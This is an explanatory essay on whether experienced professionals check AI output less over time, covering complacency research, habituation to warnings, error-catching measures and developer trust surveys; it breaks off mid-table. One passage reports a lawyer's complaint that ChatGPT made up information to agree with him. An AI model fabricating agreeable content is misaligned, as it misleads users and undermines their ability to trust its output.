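# Do experienced professionals check AI output less the longer they use it?

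## What checking consists of and what would count as a decline

Many professionals now use AI to draft code, clinical notes, contracts or analyses but remain answerable for the result, so someone has to find out whether a draft is right before relying on it. Verification effort is the time, attention and action a person spends on this. The worry that automation weakens human supervision predates generative AI. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described in 1983 how automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions.

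A developer who maintains billing software might spend her first week with a coding assistant reading every suggestion line by line, running it on an example of her own and looking up any function she doesn't recognise. By the sixth month, she might glance at a suggestion, see that it has roughly the right structure and accept it. She is putting less effort into checking, but whether she has become careless depends on what she still notices at a glance, how often the assistant is wrong by then and how serious a mistake would be.

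### The steps of a check

A full check has four steps: the developer notices that the output needs checking, inspects it, compares it with an outside reference (a specification, a source document or a test), and corrects any errors.

A check can fail at any of these points. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a programming task. Participants asked a coding agent for a function that computes a running total of a member's charges and treats approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The researchers had planted a fault in the agent's code, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to "check" its own work, would not necessarily expose the fault. A test with a cancelled charge comes closer but still misses it. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund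 exposes it, because the balance should be zero and isn't. The participant then has to understand what the wrong balance means, fix the refund logic and test again. Someone who reads the code carefully enough can also find the fault without running anything.

Some steps of checking leave clearer traces than others. Noticing leaves none, so a log looks the same whether a person decided a suggestion was safe to accept unchecked or never considered checking it. Inspection leaves at most a gap between when the suggestion appears and when the user acts, and a forty-second gap may be close reading or a phone call. A log records comparison done inside the tool, such as a test run or an opened source, but not comparison the developer does on paper or by asking a colleague. Correction leaves the clearest trace because the text changes, but people also edit for taste, and a correct output needs no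 edit however carefully someone read it.

Dissanayake and colleagues logged prompts, code changes, test runs and visits to the task description, but they caution that limited activity may reflect active reasoning and that frequent activity may be superficial. Such logs would show less activity from a developer who thinks hard for a minute than from one who asks the agent three times to check again.

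### Accepting more, checking less, catching fewer errors

Discussions often merge three claims: that people accept more of what the AI gives them, that they check less, and that they catch fewer of its errors. Each claim has its own measure. The acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions shown to a user that the user accepts. Where people review submitted work, the equivalent is the approval rate, the share of reviews that end in approval. Verification effort is how much checking people do. The interception rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the person catches.

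Suppose the developer sees 100 suggestions in her first week, 20 of them wrong. She spends a minute on each suggestion, rejects 15 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 85. The table compares that week with three possible versions of her sixth month.

| | Wrong suggestions | Time on each | Accepted | Wrong ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 20 of 100 | 60 seconds | 85 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
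| Sixth month, better assistant | 8 of 100 | 60 seconds | 94 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Sixth month, quicker reader | 20 of 100 | 30 seconds | 85 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Sixth month, subtler errors | 20 of 100 | 60 seconds | 85 | 10 of 20 (50%) |

When the assistant improves, the reviewer accepts more of its suggestions even though she checks them exactly as before. She also catches fewer errors, 6 instead of 15, because there are fewer to catch, so a decline in checking should be measured by the share of errors she catches. A reviewer who has learnt where the assistant tends to make errors can check those places directly, which halves her effort without missing more errors. When the errors become subtler, she spends the same time checking and accepts the same number of suggestions, but she now accepts ten faulty ones and rejects five good ones, a change that a manager tracking only acceptance would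 miss.

So acceptance is a poor stand-in for the other two. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that, in safety-critical work, a record that a human accepted something does not by itself establish that it is correct. Acceptance is weak evidence even of reliance, because a person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer alone, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Some laboratory studies address this by asking for the person's own answer first. They can then compute a switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to agree with the system. This fraction can seldom be computed for everyday work, since few people record their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion.

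Interception is probably what an employer or a patient cares about most, and it is the hardest of the three to observe, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise verified cases where natural errors are too rare. They also insist on counting false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. They combine the two in the sensitivity index of signal detection theory:

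d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the interception rate, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the reviewer wrongly flags, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In their numerical illustration, reviewers working without their automated checker catch 50 percent of errors if they flag 5 percent of sound work, and 78.9 percent if they flag 20 percent. Because d′ is about 1.645 in both cases, the reviewers in the second case are flagging more readily but are no better at telling good work from bad. Such tests also need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 in this illustration, so a slight decline in one reviewer would be indistinguishable from random variation.

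The interception rate can also fall without reviewers checking less. Gan and Gan distinguish between reviewers who defer to the tool, experts who have lost track of the current situation, and reviewers whose skills have deteriorated. Those in the last group may be trying as hard as ever.

### Experience of what

"Experienced" can mean experienced in the profession or with the tool. A radiologist with twenty years of practice may be new to an AI system, while a trainee may have used one daily since starting the job. Confidence in one's own skill is separate from both, because it can be misplaced at any level of either kind of experience. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants separately about their proficiency in the programming language Python, their experience with AI agents and their confidence in each finished solution. *Knowing About Knowing* also treats people's misjudgement of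 their own competence as a separate variable from the competence itself.

People's confidence in their own judgement affects how they check AI output, because they weigh it against their trust in the tool. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, takes from Lee and Moray (1992) the idea that users who trust automation more than their own judgement are more likely to go along with it. Two pathologists who trust a tool equally may therefore treat its output quite differently if one is more confident in their own judgement.

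After six months with a tool, a person also has six more months of professional experience, and the tool has often been updated. If researchers follow a single group of users and see checking fall, they cannot tell whether longer use, more professional experience or changes to the tool caused the decline unless they also have a suitable comparison group.

### Whether users learn that they were wrong

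Outcome feedback lets users learn, after accepting an output, whether it was right. Experiments can provide it immediately. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked people to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and revised their own. In half of the experimental conditions, they learned the actual outcome before moving on to the next couple.

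Little professional work provides that kind of feedback. A badly drafted contract clause may matter only if the parties have a dispute. A wrong line in a clinical note may mislead a doctor in another building, and a billing bug can surface months later, when whoever is on call has to deal with it. In the meantime, the user has good reason to count the accepted output as a success. The user also rarely finds out whether rejected suggestions would have worked. For this reason, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran experiments with and without such feedback, and they note that it may not be available in many domains.

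Tests give programmers feedback within seconds, but only on what the tests cover. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the supplied checks caught some of the agent's faults and missed others. The participants' instructions had stated that these checks covered only basic functionality.

### Complacency, bias and calibrated reliance

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Researchers typically treated the two separately before *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed one model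 for both.

The refund fault shows the difference between complacency and automation bias. A developer who only glances at the code is complacent if the assistant errs often enough, or the sums are large enough, to warrant a proper check. A developer who runs the right test, gets a balance that isn't zero, and still trusts the assistant's code shows automation bias, which can affect even people who check diligently. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a strict measure of automation bias that counts only cases where a person's initially correct judgement gives way to a wrong output from the system. It therefore leaves out problems that the system fails to flag and the person then overlooks.

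Complacency presupposes a standard for how much checking is enough. One such standard is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task justifies. Reliance here is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so people can rely on a system more or less than they trust it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects how much people rely on a system.

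Whether a check is justified depends partly on how often the output is wrong and how long a missed error takes to repair. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches three out of four errors, and a missed error takes an hour to repair. If one output in ten is wrong, checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.75 × 60 = 4.5 minutes of repair per output, which is more than the check takes. If a better tool gets only one output in a hundred wrong, checking saves 0.45 minutes and isn't worth the time. But if a missed error takes a forty-hour working week to repair, the same check saves 18 minutes per output even with the better tool. The developer's glance in the sixth month could therefore be sensible for a throwaway script but reckless for the refund logic.

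*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Someone who follows a highly accurate system on everything is merely complying by this definition, even if the results are good. The definition is useful in experiments, where the researcher knows the right answers. It is harder to apply at work, because people usually cannot tell a wrong output from a right one without doing some of the checking, and the definition does not account for the effort that takes.

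### What each kind of evidence observes

Dissanayake and colleagues separate perceived oversight (how thorough and confident people say they were) from behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). The evidence about professionals falls into similar categories.

| Evidence | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How carefully people believe they check, and how far they trust the tool | What they actually did |
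| Usage logs | Acceptances, approvals, time before a decision, tests run | Thinking, and checks made outside the tool |
| Gaze recordings | Where the eyes rest and for how long | Whether the person understood what they saw |
| Editing records | Changes between the AI's draft and the final version | Careful checks that found nothing to change |
| Experiments with planted errors | The share of known errors that people catch | Usually, behaviour over months of ordinary work |

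However checking is measured, a decline is a change over time, so the evidence has to cover the same people at least twice. If a study compares heavy and light users at a single moment, the heavy users may check less because people who were never very careful adopted the tool faster. The work also has to be comparable each time. If by the sixth month the developer writes the refund logic herself and gives the assistant only routine formatting, her average time per suggestion will fall even though she checks each kind of task as closely as she did in the first week.

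## Why checking can fall with repeated use

A developer who only glances at a suggestion in her sixth month of using an AI assistant may have concluded that the assistant is seldom wrong. Or she may have stopped noticing the suggestion panel, be monitoring other programs at the same time, or have many more suggestions to review in limited time. These explanations differ in what starts the decline in checking and what would reverse it.

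### Economising on checks that find nothing

The earlier arithmetic about when a check pays treated the error rate as known. In general, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss from a missed error and c is the cost of checking. If a check takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error costs an hour, the threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. Above that error rate, checking saves time on average.

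Users don't know p, so they have to estimate it from the results of their checks. Suppose the developer initially expects one output in ten to be wrong, and holds that belief about as firmly as if she had already seen ten outputs, one of them faulty. Her belief can be represented by a Beta(1, 9) distribution. If she assumes every output that passes her check is correct, her estimate of p after n clean checks is 1 / (10 + n). After 14 clean checks, her estimate equals the threshold of 1/24. After the 15th, it falls below the threshold to 4%, and she stops checking.

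If the assistant's true error rate is 2%, she is right to stop. But if it is 5%, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average, which is still more time than it takes. Each check has only a 4% chance of catching an error (0.05 × 0.8), so the chance of 15 clean checks in a row is about 54% (0.96^15). More than half of users in her position would therefore stop checking while it was still worthwhile, even though they started out overestimating the error rate.

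The other 46% keep checking for longer. A user who catches only one error will stop after her 39th check. With these numbers, every such user eventually stops, because she counts the errors she misses as correct outputs. Her estimated error rate therefore settles near 4%, which is below the threshold, instead of 5%. A more careful user would allow for missed errors and need 18 clean checks instead of 15. But about 48% of such users would get 18 in a row, so the careful method offers little protection against an early run of luck.

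A user who stops checking too soon may never find out, because she no longer sees the errors. Unless she learns about outcomes some other way, her estimate stays at 4% whatever the true rate is. If an update or a move to harder work raised the error rate to 15%, a check would save more than seven minutes, but she would not know. Users who overestimate the error rate discover their mistake because they keep checking, but those who underestimate it stop before they find out. Across many users, the remaining mistakes will therefore tend towards too little checking.

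This matters more when a missed error does more damage. In the example, a user who stops checking at a true error rate of 5% loses only 0.4 minutes per output. If a missed error wastes ten hours instead of one, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, and the same user would need 231 clean checks before stopping. Almost nobody would get that many in a row from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. So economising predicts that people will keep checking where they believe errors cause large losses. That belief may be wrong, especially if someone else repairs the errors. A developer who counts only her own time will use a smaller L than her employer would.

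Checking can also be partial. Suppose a six-second glance catches 30% of errors. If the true error rate is 5% and each missed error loses her an hour, the glance takes 0.1 minutes and saves 0.9 on average, which leaves her better off than the full check does. A sensible user might well switch from reading to glancing. But a glance finds an error in only about one output in 67, against one in 25 for the full check, so she would also be slower to learn that the tool had got worse.

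### Habituation and habit

Habituation is a weakening response to something that a person meets repeatedly. Unlike economising, it doesn't involve even a rough decision. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory from the 1970s that the brain forms a model of a new stimulus and automatically compares later stimuli with it. The response weakens if they match, but attention returns if something has changed.

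Habit is distinct from habituation. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision, and it forms when the action has repeatedly had a satisfactory result. Vance and colleagues place habituation at the stage of attention and habit at the stage of behaviour. In a coding tool, habituation would mean that the developer no longer notices an approval prompt, and habit would mean that she presses the accept key as soon as text appears. Habit can also sustain checking, because a developer who has always run the tests before accepting may keep doing so long after she has stopped expecting them to fail.

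Security warnings are a useful parallel because, like approval prompts, they interrupt people for a decision that usually has no visible consequence. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically by the second exposure and kept falling after that.

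That could be a passing effect of one session in a scanner, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings by gaining a symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing. Some of the software pictures were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

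Activity in the visual areas fell as warnings recurred within a day. The average number of fixations, or pauses of the eye on one spot, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed appearance. Participants had to rate how severe each item was, and they did so 99.8% of the time. They kept responding to nearly every item while looking at the items less, so a complete record of responses is poor evidence that people inspected the items.

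The scanner experiment measured attention. To see what people do when a warning matters, the same researchers ran a field experiment in which 102 students used an app store on their own phones for three weeks. Every weekday, each student chose three apps to install and rank. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and made them pass a quiz on these rules. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, which is far closer to ordinary life than the hundreds of images shown in the scanner.

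At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%.

This decline occurred in the same people over time, which makes it more relevant here than most laboratory work. Economising could explain part of it. The researchers had vetted the apps, so students who ignored a warning presumably came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But both groups faced the same risks and differed only in how their warnings looked, so beliefs about risk can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. In a survey at the end, students also still cared about the permissions, rating their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.03 out of 7 on average, against 1.97 for the harmless ones.

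The evidence that a break from warnings restores caution is weaker. The odds of refusing a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without warnings, but the result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect an increase but not a decrease.

Older experiments reviewed by Vance and colleagues suggest how habituation and habit might carry over to AI output, where the content is new each time but the frame around it stays the same. In a 2013 experiment, participants saw a dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a 2009 experiment, people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and gave the same response to new ones, even when the risk was different. A 2007 experiment moved the option buttons to random positions, and users then ignored the message less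 often in risky situations. The 2007 paper attributes this to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons would also disrupt a habitual click.

The parallel with warnings is closest for prompts to approve an action, because these look almost identical each time. It is weaker for code or clinical notes, which vary more and which someone has to read in order to use. Habituation might stop a clinician from noticing the reminder to review a draft note, without affecting how well she reads the note once she starts.

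### Attention that other work takes up

People may also check less because they are busy with something else. In the classic demonstration, from aviation research, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*). Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants were supposed to catch themselves.

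The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

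Complacency therefore appeared only when the system performed steadily and other work competed for attention. This is hard to explain if people were only economising on attention, because they should then have closely watched the consistently poor system in the constant condition. Perhaps a system whose performance keeps changing draws attention back, much as a warning does when its appearance changes.

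Professional experience doesn't seem to offer much protection against complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. This doesn't show that complacency grows with practice. The 1993 experiment showed that attention can drift away from a steady system within half an hour, but each participant spent only two hours in the simulator, so it leaves open whether users pay less attention in their sixth month than in their first.

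People searching for something miss it more often if it seldom appears. In a simulated baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. AI tools tend to improve, and as their errors become rarer, users may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Part of this effect could be sensible. A reviewer has to choose how suspicious something must look before she flags it, whatever her sensitivity index d′. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.645, for whom missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, might set this threshold to minimize the expected harm from both.

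| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Sound work wrongly flagged | Errors missed per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 2% | 44% | 4% | 1.1 |

The reviewer's interception rate halves even though she can still tell good work from bad equally well, and fewer errors get past her in total. So if interception falls after a tool improves but d′, the measure of that ability, stays constant, the reviewer has only changed how suspicious work must look before she flags it.

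It is unclear how far any of this applies to office work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on how people interact with automation and noted that the field has mostly studied sensorimotor tasks, often under emergency conditions. They question how far lessons from plane crashes and nuclear accidents apply to offices. One difference is that a malfunction in a simulator requires an immediate response, whereas a lawyer can leave a contract draft and check it later. The lawyer still has to come back to it, though, and other work can get in the way of that too.

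### Effort and workload

A person may believe that an output could well be wrong, notice everything on the screen and still let it pass because dealing with it is too much trouble. The formula for economising leaves out the time it takes to correct an error. If that takes ten minutes, catching the error saves 50 minutes instead of 60, and the chance of error at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 4.2% to 5%. Tiredness and deadlines have a similar effect because they make each minute of checking more of a burden.

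*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra work discourages people from correcting AI output. The researchers asked 2,784 people, recruited online, to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. For each figure, participants saw a table from a report and had to say whether the figure was correct. Half only had to flag wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones.

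Participants who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. This fits the idea that people avoid answers that create work for themselves. Survey researchers had already seen this in respondents who learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions. But participants who had to type also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak.

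The extra step may have put some people off flagging errors, but it may also have made others look up the right value before objecting and see that the suggestion was correct. If so, making corrections more laborious discourages unfounded objections as well as justified ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to raise a false alarm, and in medicine or billing it often would not be.

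The same experiment included two weak tests of economising. In the first, the first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. Three errors should make a user who learns from experience more suspicious, but they need not change whether she checks. Starting from the Beta(1, 9) belief, three errors would raise her estimated error rate to 31% and three correct outputs would lower it only to 8%, so at the threshold used above she would keep checking either way. The second test was a bonus for accuracy, which also had no consistent effect. The bonus was £0.75 and went only to the top 10% of participants, so it barely changed the stakes.

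Beck and colleagues also found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong values. The researchers measured these attitudes a week before the task, so the task can't have produced them. If enthusiasts also use AI tools more, that alone could make heavy users look less careful than light ones.

Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have started putting less effort into checking within minutes, but everyone saw the same three tables first, and these may have been slower to read. Participants were also still learning the task. The experiment was one short session, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that typing corrections might become more of a burden over a longer one.

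Long use of a tool could increase or decrease the effort of checking its output. Vu and colleagues report that working with automation can be mentally demanding at first and becomes less so as people learn, which should make each check easier. But if the tool produces more, there is more to check. A developer with two hours a day for reviewing can spend six minutes on each of 20 outputs, or two minutes on each of 60. With 60 outputs, she spends two-thirds less time on each one although her total reviewing time is the same, and asking her to be more vigilant wouldn't give her more time.

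### Telling the mechanisms apart

These mechanisms can operate together. A developer might stop reading suggestions closely because the assistant has been reliable, get used to accepting them, and keep doing so on a new project where errors do far more harm and her original reason no longer holds. An observation that fits one mechanism therefore doesn't rule out the others. The table lists the behaviour expected if each mechanism acted alone.

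| Mechanism | Does checking respond to the stakes? | Does it return after an error? | Does it differ between tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economising | Yes, if the user knows the stakes and bears the loss | Yes, if the user learns of the error | Yes, according to how often the user has seen each tool fail |
| Habituation and habit | Hardly, if the screen looks the same whatever the stakes | Briefly at most, unless the error changes what the user sees or does | Yes, but according to appearance and routine more than accuracy |
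| Attention | Only if high stakes draw the user away from competing work | Yes, while the error holds the user's attention | Yes, with less checking of tools that perform steadily |
| Effort and workload | Yes, but at the expense of other checks when time is short | Only if the user has time to check more | Yes, according to how laborious each tool's output is to check and correct |

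## What professionals say: confidence in AI and critical thinking

If people check less because they have come to trust a tool, those who trust it most should report checking least. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, how confident they were in generative AI and whether they thought critically when using it. The survey shows how confidence in AI relates to reported critical thinking. It can't show whether people think less critically the longer they use AI, although the paper is often read as showing that they do.

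### What the survey asked

The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. All of them used generative AI at work at least once a week, and 97% used ChatGPT. Their jobs included programming, design, office administration, finance and teaching. About 72% were under 35, and only 28 people were 45 or older, so few can have had decades of experience in their profession.

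Each participant described three real tasks, ideally one in which AI created something, one in which it supplied or processed information and one in which it gave advice. For each task, the researchers asked whether the participant had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" when doing it with the tool. After the researchers discarded vague and duplicate answers, 936 examples remained. Participants had answered yes for 555 of them, or 59%.

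Because the question includes the word "ever", someone who scrutinised her first ten AI-written reports and none of the next hundred could truthfully answer yes. Her answer would not show the decline in checking that people cite the paper for.

Critical thinking also includes more than verification. Participants did describe verifying output: 125 judged it by objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 compared it with other sources or with what they already knew. A nurse, for example, checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. But 45 participants described adjusting the style and 30 described working on the prompt, neither of which establishes whether an output is right. Because participants chose their own examples, the 59% doesn't measure how often they think critically across all their work.

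### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

For each task, participants rated their confidence in their own ability to do it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the output in the course of normal work. The scale ran from 1 (not at all confident) to 5 (extremely confident). Separate questions measured how much they tend to reflect on their work and how much they trust generative AI in general.

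Lee and colleagues then used a mixed-effects logistic regression to estimate how each of these relates to the chance of a "yes" when the others stay the same. The model also adjusts for the type of task, age, gender and whether the occupation is at high risk of automation. "Mixed-effects" here means that each participant has their own baseline, because three answers from one person tend to resemble each other. In outline, the model is

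log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline for the person + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the chance of a "yes", each x is a predictor such as confidence in AI, and each b is its coefficient. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds, and its logarithm is the log odds. A 59% chance corresponds to odds of 0.59 / 0.41, or 1.44. Adding b to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^b. For confidence in AI, b is −0.69 and e^−0.69 is about 0.5, so each extra point on the scale halves the odds. Odds of 1.44 become 0.72, which is a chance of about 42%.

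| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 59% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI, per point | −0.69 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Confidence in self, per point | +0.26 | 1.30 | 65% |
| Confidence in evaluating output, per point | +0.31 | 1.36 | 66% |
| Tendency to reflect, per standard deviation | +0.52 | 1.68 | 71% |
| General trust in AI, per standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.99 | 59% |

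The last column is only an illustration, because the size of the change depends on a person's baseline. For someone with a 90% chance of thinking critically, one more point of confidence in AI would lower that chance only to 82%.

The results for confidence in AI and for the tendency to reflect are statistically strong (p < 0.001 after a correction for testing many predictors at once). The results for the two kinds of self-confidence are weaker (p = 0.026 and p = 0.046), and general trust in AI shows no significant relationship. Lee and colleagues suggest that the task-by-task ratings may already capture whatever general trust would have explained. If so, people's general attitude to AI matters less than how well they think it handles the task at hand. For example, a lawyer might accept an email reworded by AI without checking it, but look up every case in an AI-written list of precedents.

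That is what we would expect if people saved effort by checking less when they trusted the AI, but there are other explanations. People who scrutinise output find more errors, which could lower their confidence in the AI. Or some tasks may be easy, so that the AI does them well and they need little critical thinking. The statistical model adjusts for whether a task involved creation, information or advice, but not for how difficult or important it was. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish causation.

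### Reasons and effort

Participants also explained in their own words why they had or hadn't thought critically. Of those who gave reasons for not doing so, 83 said they trusted or relied on the AI, 55 considered the task trivial and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota, for instance, used AI to save time and had little time to consider the result. Another 58 said they had difficulty inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject well enough, and 11 thought checking wasn't their job, including one who wrote marketing copy that colleagues would verify later.

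Participants' three main reasons for not checking match the factors in the economising account: errors are unlikely, an error would do little harm, and checking takes a lot of time or effort. But this is weak evidence against habituation, because people can't easily report something they have stopped noticing. One participant came close to doing so, saying of a simple rewriting task, "I just never thought about it".

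More people (116) said they had thought critically to avoid a bad outcome. One was preparing professional development records for a pharmacist's review and feared suspension if they were wrong. Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues later wrote in *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work* that the survey suggests people may review output less critically when the stakes seem low and more thoroughly when they are higher. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure the stakes, so it rests on what participants said about their motives.

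Survey respondents also reported whether six kinds of mental activity took more or less effort with AI than when doing the same task without it. The percentages below exclude people who considered an activity irrelevant to the task.

| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
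| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 16% |

Most people said evaluation took less effort with AI, but the share who said it took more effort was at least three times as high as for any other activity. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws complained that it made up information to agree with him, and that checking took valuable time.

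People with more confidence in the AI reported less effort on evaluation. On a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more), their rating was 0.23 lower for each additional point of confidence, so the least and most confident people would differ by almost one step. Higher general trust was also associated with less effort, with a drop of 0.24 per standard deviation, although it had shown no relationship with whether people thought critically at all.

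What people mean by "less effort" is harder to pin down. Lee and colleagues offer four readings:

- People do as much critical thinking as before, but AI makes it easier.
- They hand some of the critical thinking to the AI.
- They do less critical thinking.
- They are reporting that the whole task took less effort, and confusing this with critical thinking.

Only the third reading clearly means checking less. In the first, someone who asks for page references with every figure and looks each one up may check just as thoroughly in half the time. Lee and colleagues saw participants make the confusion described in the fourth, often when they were satisfied with the AI's output.

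### From a correlation to a decline

All of these effort ratings compare working with AI to working without it, rather than a person's later use of AI to their earlier use. The questionnaire had no item on how long participants had used AI, so the models don't account for it. Participants also answered only once, so the survey could not measure whether anyone's checking declined.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, among people who use AI every week, those who rate it highly for a task are less likely to report having thought critically about that task. This could produce a decline over time if confidence in AI grows with use and people think less as their confidence grows. Both of these conditions need separate evidence.

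Even if both hold, the other kinds of confidence may change as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the coefficients describe how one person changes over time. If six months of use raise a developer's confidence in AI by one point and change nothing else, her chance of thinking critically falls from 59% to 42%. If her confidence in evaluating its output also rises by a point, the chance falls to 50%, and if her confidence in her own ability rises by a point too, it falls to 56%. But if her confidence in AI rises by a point, her confidence in evaluating output stays the same, and she writes so little code herself that she loses a point of confidence in her own ability, the chance falls to 36%. So the survey doesn't show whether checking declines with use or how large a decline to expect.

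The positive coefficients for self-confidence are a reason to suspect that expertise encourages scrutiny, but they don't show that experienced professionals check more, because self-confidence can be misplaced. The researchers also didn't know which outputs were wrong, so they couldn't tell whether people who skipped critical thinking had missed any errors.

### Does trust grow as use spreads?

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known repeated survey of developers. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. If wider use of these tools brought more confidence, trust in them should have risen over the same period.

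The share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*), while the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (Shein, 2025, in *Stack Overflow*). The 2025 survey received 49,009 responses from 166 countries (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). One plausible explanation is that people who use a tool more also see more of its failures. The Decoder describes developers' frustration with code that is "almost right, but not quite".

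These surveys sample different people each year, though. Our World in Data cautions that respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. If people who took up AI in 2025 were more sceptical than earlier adopters, they could have lowered overall trust without anyone changing their mind, but this can hardly explain the whole fall. If AI users answered the trust question in both years and the samples were otherwise comparable, almost four-fifths of the 2025 users would already have been using AI in 2024. Had all of them kept their views and no newcomer trusted AI, the overall figure would still have been 34%. More likely, some existing users lost trust, or the 2025 survey reached a different mix of developers.

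The 2026 survey looks like a dramatic reversal. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. (The slightly different starting figure doesn't matter much here.) But the answer options had changed. In 2025, respondents chose between degrees of trust and distrust. In 2026, they were choosing between descriptions of when they trust AI:

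| Answer in 2026 (14,304 respondents) | Share |
|---|---|
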